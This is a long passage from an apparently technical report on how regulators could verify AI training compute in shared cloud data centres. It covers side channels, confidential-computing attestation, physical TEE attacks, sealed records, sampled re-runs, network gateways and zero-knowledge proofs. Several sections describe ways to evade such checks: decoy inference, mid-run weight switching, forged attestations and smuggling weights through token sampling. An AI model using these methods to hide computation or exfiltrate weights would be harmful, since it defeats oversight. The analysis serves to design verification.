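A tenant can also disguise its memory use by keeping it constant. In a controlled test, this reduced an attacker's accuracy from 96% to 47%, no better than guessing, even when the attacker adapted to the defence. The tenant had to keep 256 megabytes of memory in constant use, and the test didn't measure how much this would slow a real service.

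These measures don't protect a tenant from the provider or from an auditor with a sensor. Coarser readings partly protect against both. When Zhang and colleagues' spy took one reading a second, it still identified the characters with an F1 score above 40%. When the counters were hidden completely, a spy in the same virtual machine still scored 83%, because it could time its own data transfers instead. According to the researchers, a spy in a separate virtual machine can't use timing, so hiding the counters should stop it. But legitimate users would then lose a tool for tuning their programs.

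Added noise works poorly against work that repeats, because averaging *N* recordings reduces random noise by a factor of √*N*. Horvath and colleagues averaged 500 recordings for each input, which would reduce the noise about 22-fold, and a long training run repeats similar steps many thousands of times. When Nuriyev and Kulp replaced some of the experts in their data with random ones, their program still recovered some text, but less than before. Enough noise to hide a model's architecture might also stop the regulator from recognising training.

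Xiao and colleagues suggest running dummy models alongside the real one, which would use extra computing time. Gargiulo and Kulp tested a similar trick as a way to evade detection. They mixed training with decoy inference, which roughly halved the training speed. An auditor would struggle to tell a tenant protecting its architecture from one hiding a training run. Metal shielding avoids this problem and can stop radio emissions from reaching someone in the corridor, but it doesn't stop a sensor inside the server.

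If the auditor uses its own sensor, the best option is probably to process the signal on site and send out only the result. A device that reported "training", "inference" or "other" every five seconds would send at most 1.6 bits each time, or about 3.4 kilobytes a day, instead of 860 gigabytes. The labels would still show when the tenant started and stopped training. The tenant would also have to trust that the device kept no copy of the signal. If the tenant disputed an alarm, the regulator would have no recording to check.

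Alarms could create pressure to release the raw signal after all. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a detector that is trained on recordings of a tenant's declared work and flags anything different. Somebody has to make and store those recordings, and incomplete or corrupt ones can undermine the check. In tests, the detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. If that rate held for each of the AI developer's 8,000 chips, there would be about 900 false alarms an hour, far too many to settle by examining the raw signal.

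## Confidential computing: checking what runs without seeing the data

A sensor outside a chip gives only indirect evidence of what the chip is doing, and its signal may expose the tenant's secrets. Confidential computing could give a regulator better evidence while exposing less. The tenant runs its software in a trusted execution environment (TEE), which hides the data from the provider, and the chip signs a statement of which software it loaded. A regulator that has already approved that software can then confirm that the tenant is following a rule without seeing any prompts or weights.

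Technology companies developed this for privacy, and several AI services already depend on it. Its use by regulators is still a proposal.

### How attestation works

Early TEEs protected one small program at a time. Newer server processors from Intel and AMD can protect a whole virtual machine, so a tenant can move ordinary software into one with few changes. A tenant's data reaches such a machine in seven steps:

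1. **Signing key.** The manufacturer builds a secret into each chip, which the chip uses to sign statements. The manufacturer also issues a certificate that the signature belongs to a genuine chip.
2. **Memory encryption.** When the provider starts the virtual machine, the processor creates an encryption key for it and scrambles everything it writes to main memory.
3. **Isolation.** The provider's hypervisor still allocates the memory, but it can't read the contents, and the processor blocks attempts to alter or rearrange them.
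4. **Measurement.** The processor calculates a short fingerprint of the software as it loads. Changing a single character of the software would produce a different fingerprint.
5. **Attestation.** The processor signs a report containing the fingerprint and the version of its own built-in software. The report should also include a random number from whoever asked for it, so that nobody can reuse an old report.
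6. **Check.** The person or program that asked for the report verifies the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the approved software.
7. **Key release.** If both are correct, a key server sends the virtual machine the key to decrypt the tenant's data or model.

AI workloads also need the graphics chip (GPU). NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* explains that the company's GPUs have their own signing keys, so the tenant can check the GPU and the processor together before releasing any secrets. Data is encrypted as it travels between the two, but the GPU works on unencrypted data inside its own package. Traffic between GPUs is also unencrypted on servers with H100 chips; NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips encrypt it.

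An attestation shows which program the chip loaded, but that program could still be harmful. A program that sends every user's data to another server would still have a valid attestation. Somebody therefore has to read the source code and confirm that the running program came from it. An attacker who exploits a bug after the program starts may also change its behaviour without changing the measurement taken when it was loaded.

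### WhatsApp and Apple

WhatsApp encrypts messages so that its owner, Meta, can't read them. But an AI model has to read a user's messages to summarise them, and phones aren't powerful enough for the models Meta wants to use. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) describes a service that runs these models in confidential virtual machines on AMD processors and NVIDIA H100s.

When a user asks for a summary, the phone connects through another company's relay, which hides the phone's internet address from Meta. Meta's system assigns a virtual machine without knowing who the user is, so an attacker can't send a particular user to a compromised machine. The phone then checks the machine's attestation and looks for its fingerprint in a log kept by an outside company, currently Cloudflare. If the phone finds the fingerprint, it encrypts the messages with a key that only it and the virtual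 machine can use. The machine returns the summary and has no access to the messages after the session.

The outside log matters because Meta both writes the software and runs the servers. To run a version that copied people's messages, Meta would have to put that version's fingerprint in the log, where researchers could find it.

The security firm Trail of Bits audited the service before its launch and found 28 problems, eight of them severe (*What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, 2026). In one case, the system loaded some settings after the measurement, so a malicious employee could have changed what the software did while the attestation still looked valid. Another flaw would have let someone who broke into one machine keep reusing its attestation. Meta fixed 16 problems completely and four partly, and chose to leave eight minor ones. A regulator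 that approved monitoring software without a similar audit could easily miss flaws like these.

Meta owns the servers that run WhatsApp's service. Apple also began by running Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests too demanding for an iPhone, only on its own chips in its own data centres. In June 2026, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that part of the service would run on Google Cloud, making Apple a tenant there. NVIDIA says the new servers use its Blackwell chips in confidential mode.

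Apple devices will send data only to software that Apple has approved, and Apple promises to publish all of that software for inspection. Apple also keeps a permanent list of the Google machines in the service. For components that could leak users' data, it requires attestation based on keys from at least two independent manufacturers. Google provides the building and the servers, but the design is meant to stop Google from reading the requests.

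### Protecting the model as well as the prompts

A frontier developer that rents chips also wants to keep its weights secret from the provider. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes a design that protects weights and prompts. The developer encrypts the weights before uploading them. A program inside the TEE then sends its attestation to a key server, which releases the decryption key only if the attestation is correct. Users encrypt their prompts so that only the same program can read them.

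The program contains no secrets and is a general loader that can run many different models, so the developer and the provider can both read its code, and users can too if it is open source. If only one party compiled the program, that party could secretly add something that wasn't in the published code. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore recommend a build process that always produces an identical program from the same code, so that each party can compile it and compare the results.

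The key server is an obvious target. If it belongs to the developer's cloud account, a thief who takes over an administrator's login can change the rules and release the key to themselves. The developer can run the key server on its own machine instead, but then has to build a secure one. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also describe a key server inside the TEE, where the key never leaves the protected area. For particularly risky models, they suggest keeping the key server offline except when someone needs to load the weights.

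An auditor could read the general loader without learning how the model works. But developers may consider their fast inference software a trade secret, so they would probably want the auditor to review it privately rather than publish it themselves.

### What a regulator could check

Gloria Z points out that an auditor could do the same check as a user's phone. The company would let the auditor request attestations from all its deployments, and the approved software would carry out the regulator's rules. It could do this in several ways:

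- It could record how much computing each job used and regularly add a summary to a log that nobody can secretly edit.
- It could pass every prompt through a safety filter before the model answers. Flagged prompts could go to a second confidential system that decides what to do.
- It could refuse requests that lack a valid permission, such as proof of age, without anyone linking the user's identity to the prompts.

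A filter can leak information even when nobody can read the prompts. If flagged prompts produced more network traffic, for instance, the operator could count them. Meta's design therefore hides how much traffic goes to its classification models.

Approved software could also help test the AI developer's claim, in the earlier three-tenant example, that it trained three models and not one. The training program could start each new job from random weights and record that it had done so. A record of three such starts, each followed by about 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, would support the claim. Large training runs often crash and resume, so the program would also have to recognise its own saved weights.

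The regulator would see three dates and three totals, or just a confirmation that each job was under the limit, but it wouldn't see the weights.

Developers change their training code all the time, and every change produces a new fingerprint. The regulator would have to approve either each version or only a small monitoring program that the rest of the code couldn't bypass. Approving only the monitor would be much less work, if engineers could make it secure.

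### What training costs

Confidential computing is more mature for inference than for training. Pattern Labs and Anthropic leave training out of their design. NVIDIA reports that confidential mode reduced inference throughput by 1–7.5% on a server with its B300 chips. In *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, Verma and Drean (2026) found that the delay between words of an answer grew by about 1% with well-adapted software, but more than doubled in some tests with unadapted software and few simultaneous users. Verma and Drean work for Tinfoil, which sells private inference.

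They also measured training, which was 18–32% slower. The calculations inside the GPU take no longer, but encryption slows the transfer of commands and data to and from it. Training that updated all of a model's weights was 18% slower in one test and 21% slower in another. Training that updated only a small set of added weights was about 30% slower, because each step involved less calculation and the delay took up a larger share of the time.

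If confidential computing cut training speed by 18–21%, a 90-day training run would take 110 to 114 days. But Verma and Drean adapted finished models on single servers, so their figures may not hold for a frontier run. NVIDIA's confidential mode supports at most eight GPUs per virtual machine, so the AI developer's 8,000 chips would need at least 1,000 virtual machines, all of which would have to check each other's attestations and encrypt the traffic between servers.

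Two research teams avoided some of these drawbacks by training on ordinary GPUs and using a TEE only to check the work. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) considers a customer who pays a company to adapt a secret model to the customer's data. The company stores intermediate results, and a TEE later re-runs a sample of the work to check that the company followed the agreement. The customer never sees the weights. Training a model with 14 billion parameters took 11–28% longer, and the company had to store 179–304 gigabytes for every 2,048 training examples. The researchers also trained a small image model entirely inside a TEE, which took about 31 times as long as normal.

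*Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu and colleagues, 2026) explicitly includes a regulator that wants proof that a company used differential privacy, a method that protects the people whose records are in the training data. The company limits each record's influence on the model and adds random noise, which makes it hard to tell whether any particular person's record was included. The noise also makes the model less accurate, so the company may be tempted to leave it out.

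In this system, the GPU calculates each update to the model, and the TEE adds the noise and keeps the official copy of the weights. The TEE recalculates about 10% of the steps, which it chooses secretly. If the company faked 50 steps, the chance of catching at least one would be 99.5% (1 − 0.9<sup>50</sup>). On language models, training took 4.4–14.9% longer than without the checks, while training entirely inside the processor's TEE would have taken eight to nine times as long. The regulator would get a certificate without seeing anyone's records, which could suit a hospital that trains a model on its patients' data.

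These experiments used one GPU and language models with fewer than 400 million parameters. A frontier model would be far harder to check this way, because the TEE has to repeat some of the GPU's work on a much slower processor. Both systems can show that a company followed the rules, but they leave a tenant's data readable to whoever controls the GPU.

### Hidden from the provider and the regulator

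Confidential mode protects a tenant from its provider whether or not the tenant is running approved software. A developer could therefore use it to hide an unreported training run.

NVIDIA's confidential mode disables the chip's performance counters, which record in detail what a program is doing. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, explain that an attacker could use the counters to infer a tenant's activity. The mode also limits the provider to "anonymous card health-only" information through the server's management system. A separate development mode leaves the counters on for tenants who want to tune their programs.

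These restrictions could disable some of the detectors described earlier, such as Rahman and Tajdari's, which relies on nine readings from the chip. If temperature and power count as health information, the provider might keep those two and lose most of the others. It would still have some evidence from outside the chip:

| Evidence | Ordinary virtual machine | Confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| Bills and rental dates | Available | Available |
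| Power measured outside the chip | Available | Available |
| Amount and timing of network traffic | Available | Available |
| Chip readings through the management system | Detailed | Health information only |
| Performance counters | Available | Disabled |
| Code and data in main memory | Readable by the hypervisor | Encrypted |
| Signed proof of the software loaded | None | Available if the tenant shares it |

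A regulator could ask NVIDIA to turn the counters back on to help estimate how many operations a tenant had used, but that would reopen the leak NVIDIA closed. In the CounterSEVeillance attacks, which Gloria Z cites, performance counters revealed secrets from inside a TEE because the processor's activity depended on the data.

A safer option is for the approved software to do the counting inside the TEE. It can estimate the total from the size of the model and the amount of text processed, without the chip's counters. It could then release one rounded figure a month, which would reveal much less about the tenant's business than a live feed.

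This works only if the tenant agrees to run that software. A law could require tenants to run it if they use confidential mode on more than a certain number of chips. The hospital could then keep its eight servers fully private, while the AI developer would have to choose between approved software and ordinary telemetry.

### The rest of the data centre

An attestation covers one virtual machine. Gloria Z warns that the operator could start a second one with different software, and that neither could detect what the other was doing. An auditor might receive valid attestations that appeared to cover the whole building while some of its chips ran something else.

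Gloria Z gives the example of a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second. If the operator secretly used 1% of them, it could reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations in

$$\frac{10^{24}}{100 \times 10^{15}} = 10^7 \text{ seconds} \approx 116 \text{ days}.$$

That is the "strict threshold" in a treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on AI risk. The calculation assumes the chips run at full speed, and at 40% of that speed they would need about 290 days.

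The gap is less serious for the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations. At 40% of full speed, the same 100 chips would take almost eight years to reach it. Reaching it in 90 days would take about 3,200 chips, a third of those in the building, and the operator would find the electricity use much harder to explain.

An auditor could narrow the gap by requiring an attestation from every chip. NVIDIA's confidential mode assigns each GPU to only one virtual machine at a time, so a GPU running approved software can't also be working for another virtual machine. However, attestation normally happens only at start-up, and the operator could later restart the GPU with other software.

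Repeated checks at random times would help. Suppose the operator diverted all 10,000 chips for 1% of the day, about 14 minutes. If the auditor checked each chip once a day at an unpredictable moment, about 100 checks would fail. But the auditor can't check a chip it doesn't know about, so it would still need to count the machines or measure the building's power use. Gloria Z lists this among the problems with no settled solution.

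A cloud provider knows which servers each tenant rents, so it could compare the attestations the AI developer submits with the developer's 8,000 chips and ask about any chips that lack one.

### Attacks by someone with access to the machine

In October 2025, researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that can extract secret keys from Intel and AMD processors, in some cases from fully updated machines. The attacker needs physical access to the server and equipment that, according to The Hacker News (2025), costs less than $1,000.

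An attacker with a stolen signing key can produce false attestations. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that the researchers forged one with nonsensical measurements and that it passed at Intel's highest trust level. SecurityWeek reports that they could also defeat NVIDIA's protections and run AI workloads outside any TEE. A regulator relying on attestation could therefore receive an attestation of approved software from a machine running something else.

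The manufacturers don't promise to stop such attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says AMD plans no fix because physical attacks are outside the scope of its protection. Intel takes the same position, and NVIDIA excludes "sophisticated physical attacks". *TEE Anchor* (2026) argues that a real solution requires new hardware and that waiting for it isn't realistic. It proposes that organisations vouch for particular machines to supplement the chip's signature.

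For most cloud tenants, the main danger is a dishonest data-centre employee, and locked cages and cameras reduce that risk. A regulator has a harder problem because the company it is checking may own the machines. That company would have plenty of time to attack them and could not credibly vouch for them.

A developer that rents its chips would usually need the provider's help to tamper with them. An independent provider is therefore useful to the regulator, but Heim and colleagues warned that it is less useful if it profits from the developer's success. The provider can also be a threat to the developer. SpaceXAI has physical access to the servers it rents to Anthropic, a competitor, so Anthropic can't rely fully on an attestation to show that its weights are safe there.

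### Trusting the chip makers

Attestation lets a regulator check what is running without taking the provider's word for it, but the regulator has to trust the company that made the chip. Gloria Z notes that anyone who controls a manufacturer's certifying keys could create valid attestations for any software, without having a chip. Outsiders can't fully inspect how a manufacturer designs its chips or stores its keys.

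A manufacturer can also make mistakes. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how researchers used software alone to extract the secret from which AMD's EPYC Milan processors derive their signing keys, so guarding the building wouldn't have prevented the attack.

Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all American companies. The European Commission might accept attestations from their chips when it checks a developer's report, but China would probably not accept them as proof that the United States was obeying a treaty. Apple's requirement for two independent manufacturers makes forgery harder, since an attacker would need to compromise both, but it offers less protection against a government that can pressure both companies.

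Some critics conclude that such hardware shouldn't be used for AI oversight. Gloria Z sums up their usual argument as "SGX is broken; you can't trust Intel". SGX is Intel's older TEE, which has had a long series of security flaws. Gloria Z replies that complex systems always have bugs, and that finding many of them doesn't prove the basic approach is wrong. Trail of Bits similarly blamed the problems at WhatsApp on the implementation, not on TEEs themselves.

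Gloria Z also expects commercial demand to improve the technology, because companies like Apple and Meta need their customers to believe their privacy promises. Publicly available chip designs, such as those from the OpenTitan project, could let outsiders check more of the hardware, though the factories would remain hard to inspect. But ordinary customers rarely need protection from a government or from an owner willing to take the server apart, so the market may fix software flaws quickly and leave physical ones unfixed.

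The critics have the better case when rival states are checking each other, because each state controls its own buildings and may have influence over the manufacturers. Their case is weaker when a regulator is checking a developer that rents from an independent cloud company. To cheat, the developer would have to defeat the attestation and also explain why the bills and power readings didn't match it. Without attestation, the regulator would usually have to rely on the developer's own report, which is much easier to fake.

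## Sealed records and re-running of samples in a trusted facility

Attestation works only if the regulator trusts the chip's manufacturer. Other designs rely on records that nobody can change afterwards. The operator of a data centre gives the regulator a fingerprint of its records but keeps the records themselves. The regulator later picks a few records at random, and the operator has to produce them for checking in a facility that both sides have secured. The regulator learns only whether they passed.

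Most of these designs come from research on treaties between rival states, and they assume that one organisation runs the whole data centre. In a shared cloud, the provider runs the data centre but the tenants hold the records.

### Hashes, snapshots and re-runs

The fingerprint is a hash, like the one a chip takes of its software for attestation. A public formula calculates a hash (often 32 bytes long) from a file of any size, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second file with the same hash. Once an operator hands over the hash of a record, it can no longer swap that record for another, so this step is called a hash commitment. The operator must make the commitment before it knows which records the regulator will pick.

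A matching hash shows that nobody has altered a record, but the record could have been false from the start. In their fine-tuning system, Jin and colleagues therefore check the hashes before re-running any of the work.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) introduced the use of stored snapshots to check compliance with rules on AI training, adapting a method for proving who had trained a model. At random moments, each chip's firmware would copy and hash the model weights in the chip's memory. The developer would keep a transcript of the training run, including the data, the settings and saved versions of the weights. An inspector who found a hash on a chip would ask for the matching transcript and choose some pairs of consecutive saved versions. Repeating the training from the first version in each pair should produce the second.

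A re-run rarely matches the original exactly, because different chips add numbers in different orders and round them differently. In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured how much honest re-runs differ on ten GPUs and used the results to set a tolerance. They then tried to cheat by skipping data, calculating at lower precision and making changes small enough to stay within the tolerance. None of these attacks succeeded, and the checks added 14.3% to the computation. But the checkers saw the training data, so a developer that wanted to keep its data secret would need the re-run to happen somewhere more private.

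### A gateway on the outside cables

Shavit's snapshots depend on software inside each chip. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes recording network traffic instead. Taps on every cable between the data centre and the outside world would hash the data that crosses it, but the cables between the chips would not be tapped. The regulator would store the hashes and could later demand the data behind any of them. A separate facility would then repeat the computation to see whether it produces the same traffic. After enough successful checks, the regulator can conclude that the chips had little time left for undeclared work.

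An operator could still try to smuggle out the results of a secret job. Network packets contain fields that the sender can fill freely, and even the gaps between packets can carry a message. The proposed "Secure Gateway Device" closes most of these routes:

- It overwrites the free fields with random numbers that both sides generate together, so neither side can choose them.
- It holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule.
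- Optical splitters, which divide the light in a fibre, give each side a copy of what the other side's equipment sends. The operator can confirm that only hashes reach the regulator, and the regulator can confirm that nobody has changed them.

With this arrangement, the two sides don't need to agree on any processor that both of them trust.

A hash can leak information when the data it covers has few possible values. If each hash covered a single token of a chatbot's answer, the regulator could hash all 200,000 or so possible tokens in advance and look up the match. Cankaya and colleagues recommend sending at least ten tokens at a time, or hashing about 100 packets together.

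The researchers expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, with parts costing less than labour. Nobody has built one, but the separate components exist. Germany's stock exchange, for example, uses dozens of network taps to record the exact timing of trades. The researchers' simulation, written in Python, handled about 39 megabits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits.

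The operator would also have to store the data that was hashed. For 100,000 chips answering users' questions, the researchers estimate that this would take at most 1,260 petabytes a year, or about €22.5 million of hard drives. That is under 1% of the cost of such a data centre.

The largest remaining gap is in the AI's own answers. A model picks its words partly at random, so an operator could hide data in those choices. Re-running the model with the same random numbers exposes most of this, but rounding differences could still conceal about 0.1 bits per token. With 200,000 chips each producing 2,000 tokens a second, that is 40 megabits per second, enough to smuggle out a terabyte-sized model in under three days. The AI developer in the earlier three-tenant example, with 8,000 chips, would need about 15 days to smuggle out a model with 130 billion parameters. Software that gives identical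 results every time would close most of this gap, and the Chinese company DeepSeek has published some software of this kind.

### The trusted facility

The gateway only collects evidence. The samples must be re-run in a facility that protects the operator's secrets from the regulator and the regulator's test from the operator.

Baker and colleagues describe how two rival states could share a trusted facility. The inspecting side supplies and runs the computers, so it knows that nobody has rigged the result. The inspected side controls the room around them. It blocks radio signals, searches people for storage devices as they leave, and limits how much information gets out. If each check produces only "pass" or "fail", 300 checks can release at most 300 bits, far too few to contain a model's weights.

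Network taps are one of six layers of verification in Baker and colleagues' scheme, alongside security features in chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and the work of intelligence agencies. Each layer is meant to catch violations without the others, so that a flaw in the taps wouldn't ruin the whole system.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at Oxford University, proposed a similar facility in 2025. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes a "neutral mutually verified data center" that the parties to a treaty would build and secure together. The hashes could come from confidential computing or from network equipment. The researchers think rules on data centres could become verifiable within a few years of serious effort, but they say a realistic plan for the neutral facility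 still needs to be developed.

Scher and Thiergart (2024) are more doubtful in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, calling mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order" because a re-run needs the code and weights, which may be among a government's most sensitive secrets. They see more promise in limiting the connections between chips. For example, a group of 128 chips could have fast links inside the group and a slow link to everything else. The group could still run models for users but couldn't contribute efficiently to a large training run, and inspectors wouldn't have to see any code.

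The facility would need a lot of hardware even to check a single company. Suppose the AI developer saved its weights 10,000 times in 90 days, or about every 13 minutes. Re-running 300 of the intervals between saves would take 3% of the original computing. A facility with 240 chips of the same kind would need about 90 days to do this.

### How many records to check

If a share *f* of the records is false and the regulator checks *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is

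$$1 - (1 - f)^n.$$

If 1% of the records are false, checking 300 at random gives a 1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 95%, chance of finding at least one false record. The total number of records hardly affects this, so the regulator needs about 300 checks whether the data centre has 100,000 records or a billion. Larger sites therefore disclose a smaller share of their records. An operator with a million records would open 0.03% of them.

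Rare violations need more checks, because most random picks miss them. The table assumes a million records.

| False records | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one | Share of records opened |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 29 | 0.003% |
| 10,000 | About 300 | 0.03% |
| 1,000 | About 3,000 | 0.3% |
| 100 | About 30,000 | 3% |
| 1 | 950,000 | 95% |

Sampling therefore suits violations that use a lot of computing. Shavit considered a company with 100,000 H100s and calculated how many chips an inspector would have to examine each year to have a 90% chance of catching an illegal training run within 30 days of its end. For a run of about 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the inspector would need to examine 771 chips. A run 13 times larger would require only 60, but one the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, would require about 24,300.

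More checks also mean more false alarms. When Su and colleagues reused their tolerance with other data, settings and chips, the check wrongly rejected 0.055% of honest work on average. If those errors were independent, 300 checks would give an honest developer a 15% chance of failing at least one. A regulator would have to treat a single failure as a reason to look again.

If an AI developer falsely claims that it trained three models rather than one, the lie is hard to detect by random sampling because nearly all of the developer's records could still be true. Only the points where one model supposedly ended and the next began would be false. Shavit suggests requiring every run to start from random weights that a published formula generates from a short number. To check the claim, the facility could regenerate the three sets of starting weights and repeat the first interval of each run.

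A careful cheater could start the second model honestly and switch to the first model's weights an hour later. Only one interval among thousands would be false, and random checks would probably miss it. Baker and colleagues recommend catching such switches by running tests that need little computation on every interval, such as looking for a sudden jump in the weights. The tests could run inside the facility, so the regulator would get the result without seeing the weights. However, these tests have not been tried much, and someone may find a way around them.

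### Who can answer for encrypted traffic

Cankaya and colleagues would ideally place the gateway just after the data centre decrypts incoming traffic, so that the gateway hashes readable data. If the traffic stays encrypted inside the building, the gateway hashes the encrypted version, and the operator keeps the keys so that the facility can decrypt the traffic later.

A cloud provider often doesn't have those keys. A tenant with bare-metal servers can encrypt its data on its own machines, so the provider sees only encrypted data passing through. If the regulator picked one of those hashes, the provider could at best supply the encrypted data, which nobody could connect to a computation. Carpathia was in a similar position with Megaupload's data.

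The tenant would therefore have to answer requests for records. The provider could host the taps and confirm which servers the traffic came from, while the tenant kept the readable records and the keys and delivered the chosen records to the facility. The tenant would also need its own optical splitter on the line to the regulator, so that it didn't have to rely on the provider's word that only hashes were leaving the building.

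Keeping these records creates a risk for the tenant's users. Servers normally discard the key to a connection when it ends, so that a thief who breaks in later can't decrypt old traffic. A tenant that had to answer challenges for a year would have to keep a year of keys or conversations. WhatsApp's private AI service couldn't do this, because its design requires the server to lose access to users' messages after each session. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping such records encrypted except when the trusted facility uses them. That would help protect the conversations from thieves, but a court could still demand them.

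Some records will also go missing for innocent reasons, such as a failed disk or a tenant that has gone out of business. Shavit treats a refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt, as in a financial audit, but a tenant that has lost its key isn't refusing to cooperate. If tenants innocently lost 0.1% of their records, a regulator making 300 checks would have a 26% chance of hitting at least one missing record. Excusing such gaps, however, would show cheats how much they could hide.

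### Keeping other tenants out of the sample

A sample can include a co-tenant's data if one hash covers several customers' traffic. Cankaya and colleagues give an example in which each hash covers 150 packets and each packet carries one token. If one user's answer is 120 tokens long and the next user's is 70, the first hash covers the whole first answer and 30 tokens of the second. The facility needs both answers to reproduce that hash. On a cable that several tenants share, the first answer could come from the AI developer's chatbot and the second from the hospital's assistant.

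The regulator might also use many of its random checks on patients' questions and shopkeepers' invoices instead of the developer's work if it drew from one list of hashes for the whole building. Training sends little data out of the building, while a service that answers questions sends data out all day. The hospital and the start-up have less than 1% of the chips in the example, but they could produce a large part of the outside traffic while the developer is training.

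Re-running a model to check one user's prompt can expose other users' prompts to the facility, even when only one tenant is involved. Servers process users' prompts in batches, and in some mixture-of-experts models the other prompts in a batch affect which experts the model chooses. Baker and colleagues say the facility would then have to repeat the whole batch to get the same answer. The regulator would still see only the result.

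Sealing each tenant's records separately would solve the first two problems. Baker and colleagues consider taps on a server, for example at its network card, much easier to build than taps on individual chips. Large tenants rent whole servers, so the taps could keep a separate list of hashes for each. The regulator would then draw only from the AI developer's list, and could choose samples by hours of chip use instead of by traffic. The hospital's assistant and the start-up share a chip, so separating their records would require software that both tenants trusted. The simplest solution is to use bills to identify small tenants and leave them out.

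If the other tenants are not monitored, the developer could send hidden results through a neighbour's connection. To prevent this, the provider would have to put the developer's servers in a section with no link to the rest of the building except through the gateway, not even shared storage. This would also keep the other tenants' traffic out of the gateway, which changes details of the traffic and may hold packets for around ten milliseconds.

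Even a separate list of hashes reveals something about the tenant. If the gateway produces one hash for every 100 packets, the number of hashes per hour shows how busy the service is. Producing one hash a minute, regardless of traffic, would hide this. None of these designs for individual tenants appears to have been tested.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about secret data is true and reveals nothing else. The developer first commits to its model with a kind of fingerprint. It then writes the computation as a very large set of equations and produces a short proof that some secret numbers satisfy all of them. Anyone can check the proof, usually within seconds. The regulator doesn't need a trusted facility or a trusted chip, and no other tenant's data is involved.

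The difficulty is the time it takes to produce the proof. The review *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, November 2026) reports that proving one step of fine-tuning takes two to four minutes for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. That is about 1,000 times as long as the step itself, even though the step changes only a small set of added weights. At the same ratio, the AI developer's 8,000 chips would need almost 250 years to prove a 90-day training run.

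Proofs for running a trained model now take much less computing than they used to. One older system takes about 13 minutes to prove that a model with 13 billion parameters has processed 2,048 tokens. The fastest system in the review, from the company Attestable, proves 53 tokens a second on one H100 for Google's 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4. Cankaya and colleagues assume that a chip serving users produces about 2,000 tokens a second, so proving every answer might still take nearly 40 chips for each chip serving users.

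Proving only a random sample of steps would reduce the computing needed. In a training run of a million steps, 300 proofs that each take 1,000 times as much computing as a step would add about 30% to the total. But the fine-tuning systems in the review only go up to 13 billion parameters, and memory is already a problem at that size. Proving one step for a 7-billion-parameter model uses 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, which fits on an 80-gigabyte chip only because the system handles one layer at a time.

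A regulator could also ask a developer to prove its model's test score, which is simpler than proving how the model was trained. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the developer commits to its finished model before the auditor chooses the test questions, so it can't adjust the model to suit them. It then proves the score without revealing the weights. For a model with 13 billion parameters and a text of 512 tokens, the main operations took 131 seconds to prove, so 300 such texts would take about 11 hours on one chip. This could show a regulator that a model had passed a safety test, which a cloud provider can't tell from its readings. However, the auditor has to know the model's architecture, which frontier developers often keep secret, and the score doesn't show how much computing went into the training.

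Faster methods tend to reveal more. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a check that commits to a model's whole calculation in about 6 milliseconds, while an earlier zero-knowledge system needed 388 seconds to prove the same kind of calculation. But each check reveals some of the model's weights and intermediate results. A regulator that ran thousands of checks on different parts of the model could collect a growing share of it.

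A proof also covers only the work that a developer declares. If a developer proved that it had trained three models under the limit, the regulator would still need the cloud provider's bills to see whether the developer had paid for enough extra chip-hours to train a fourth.
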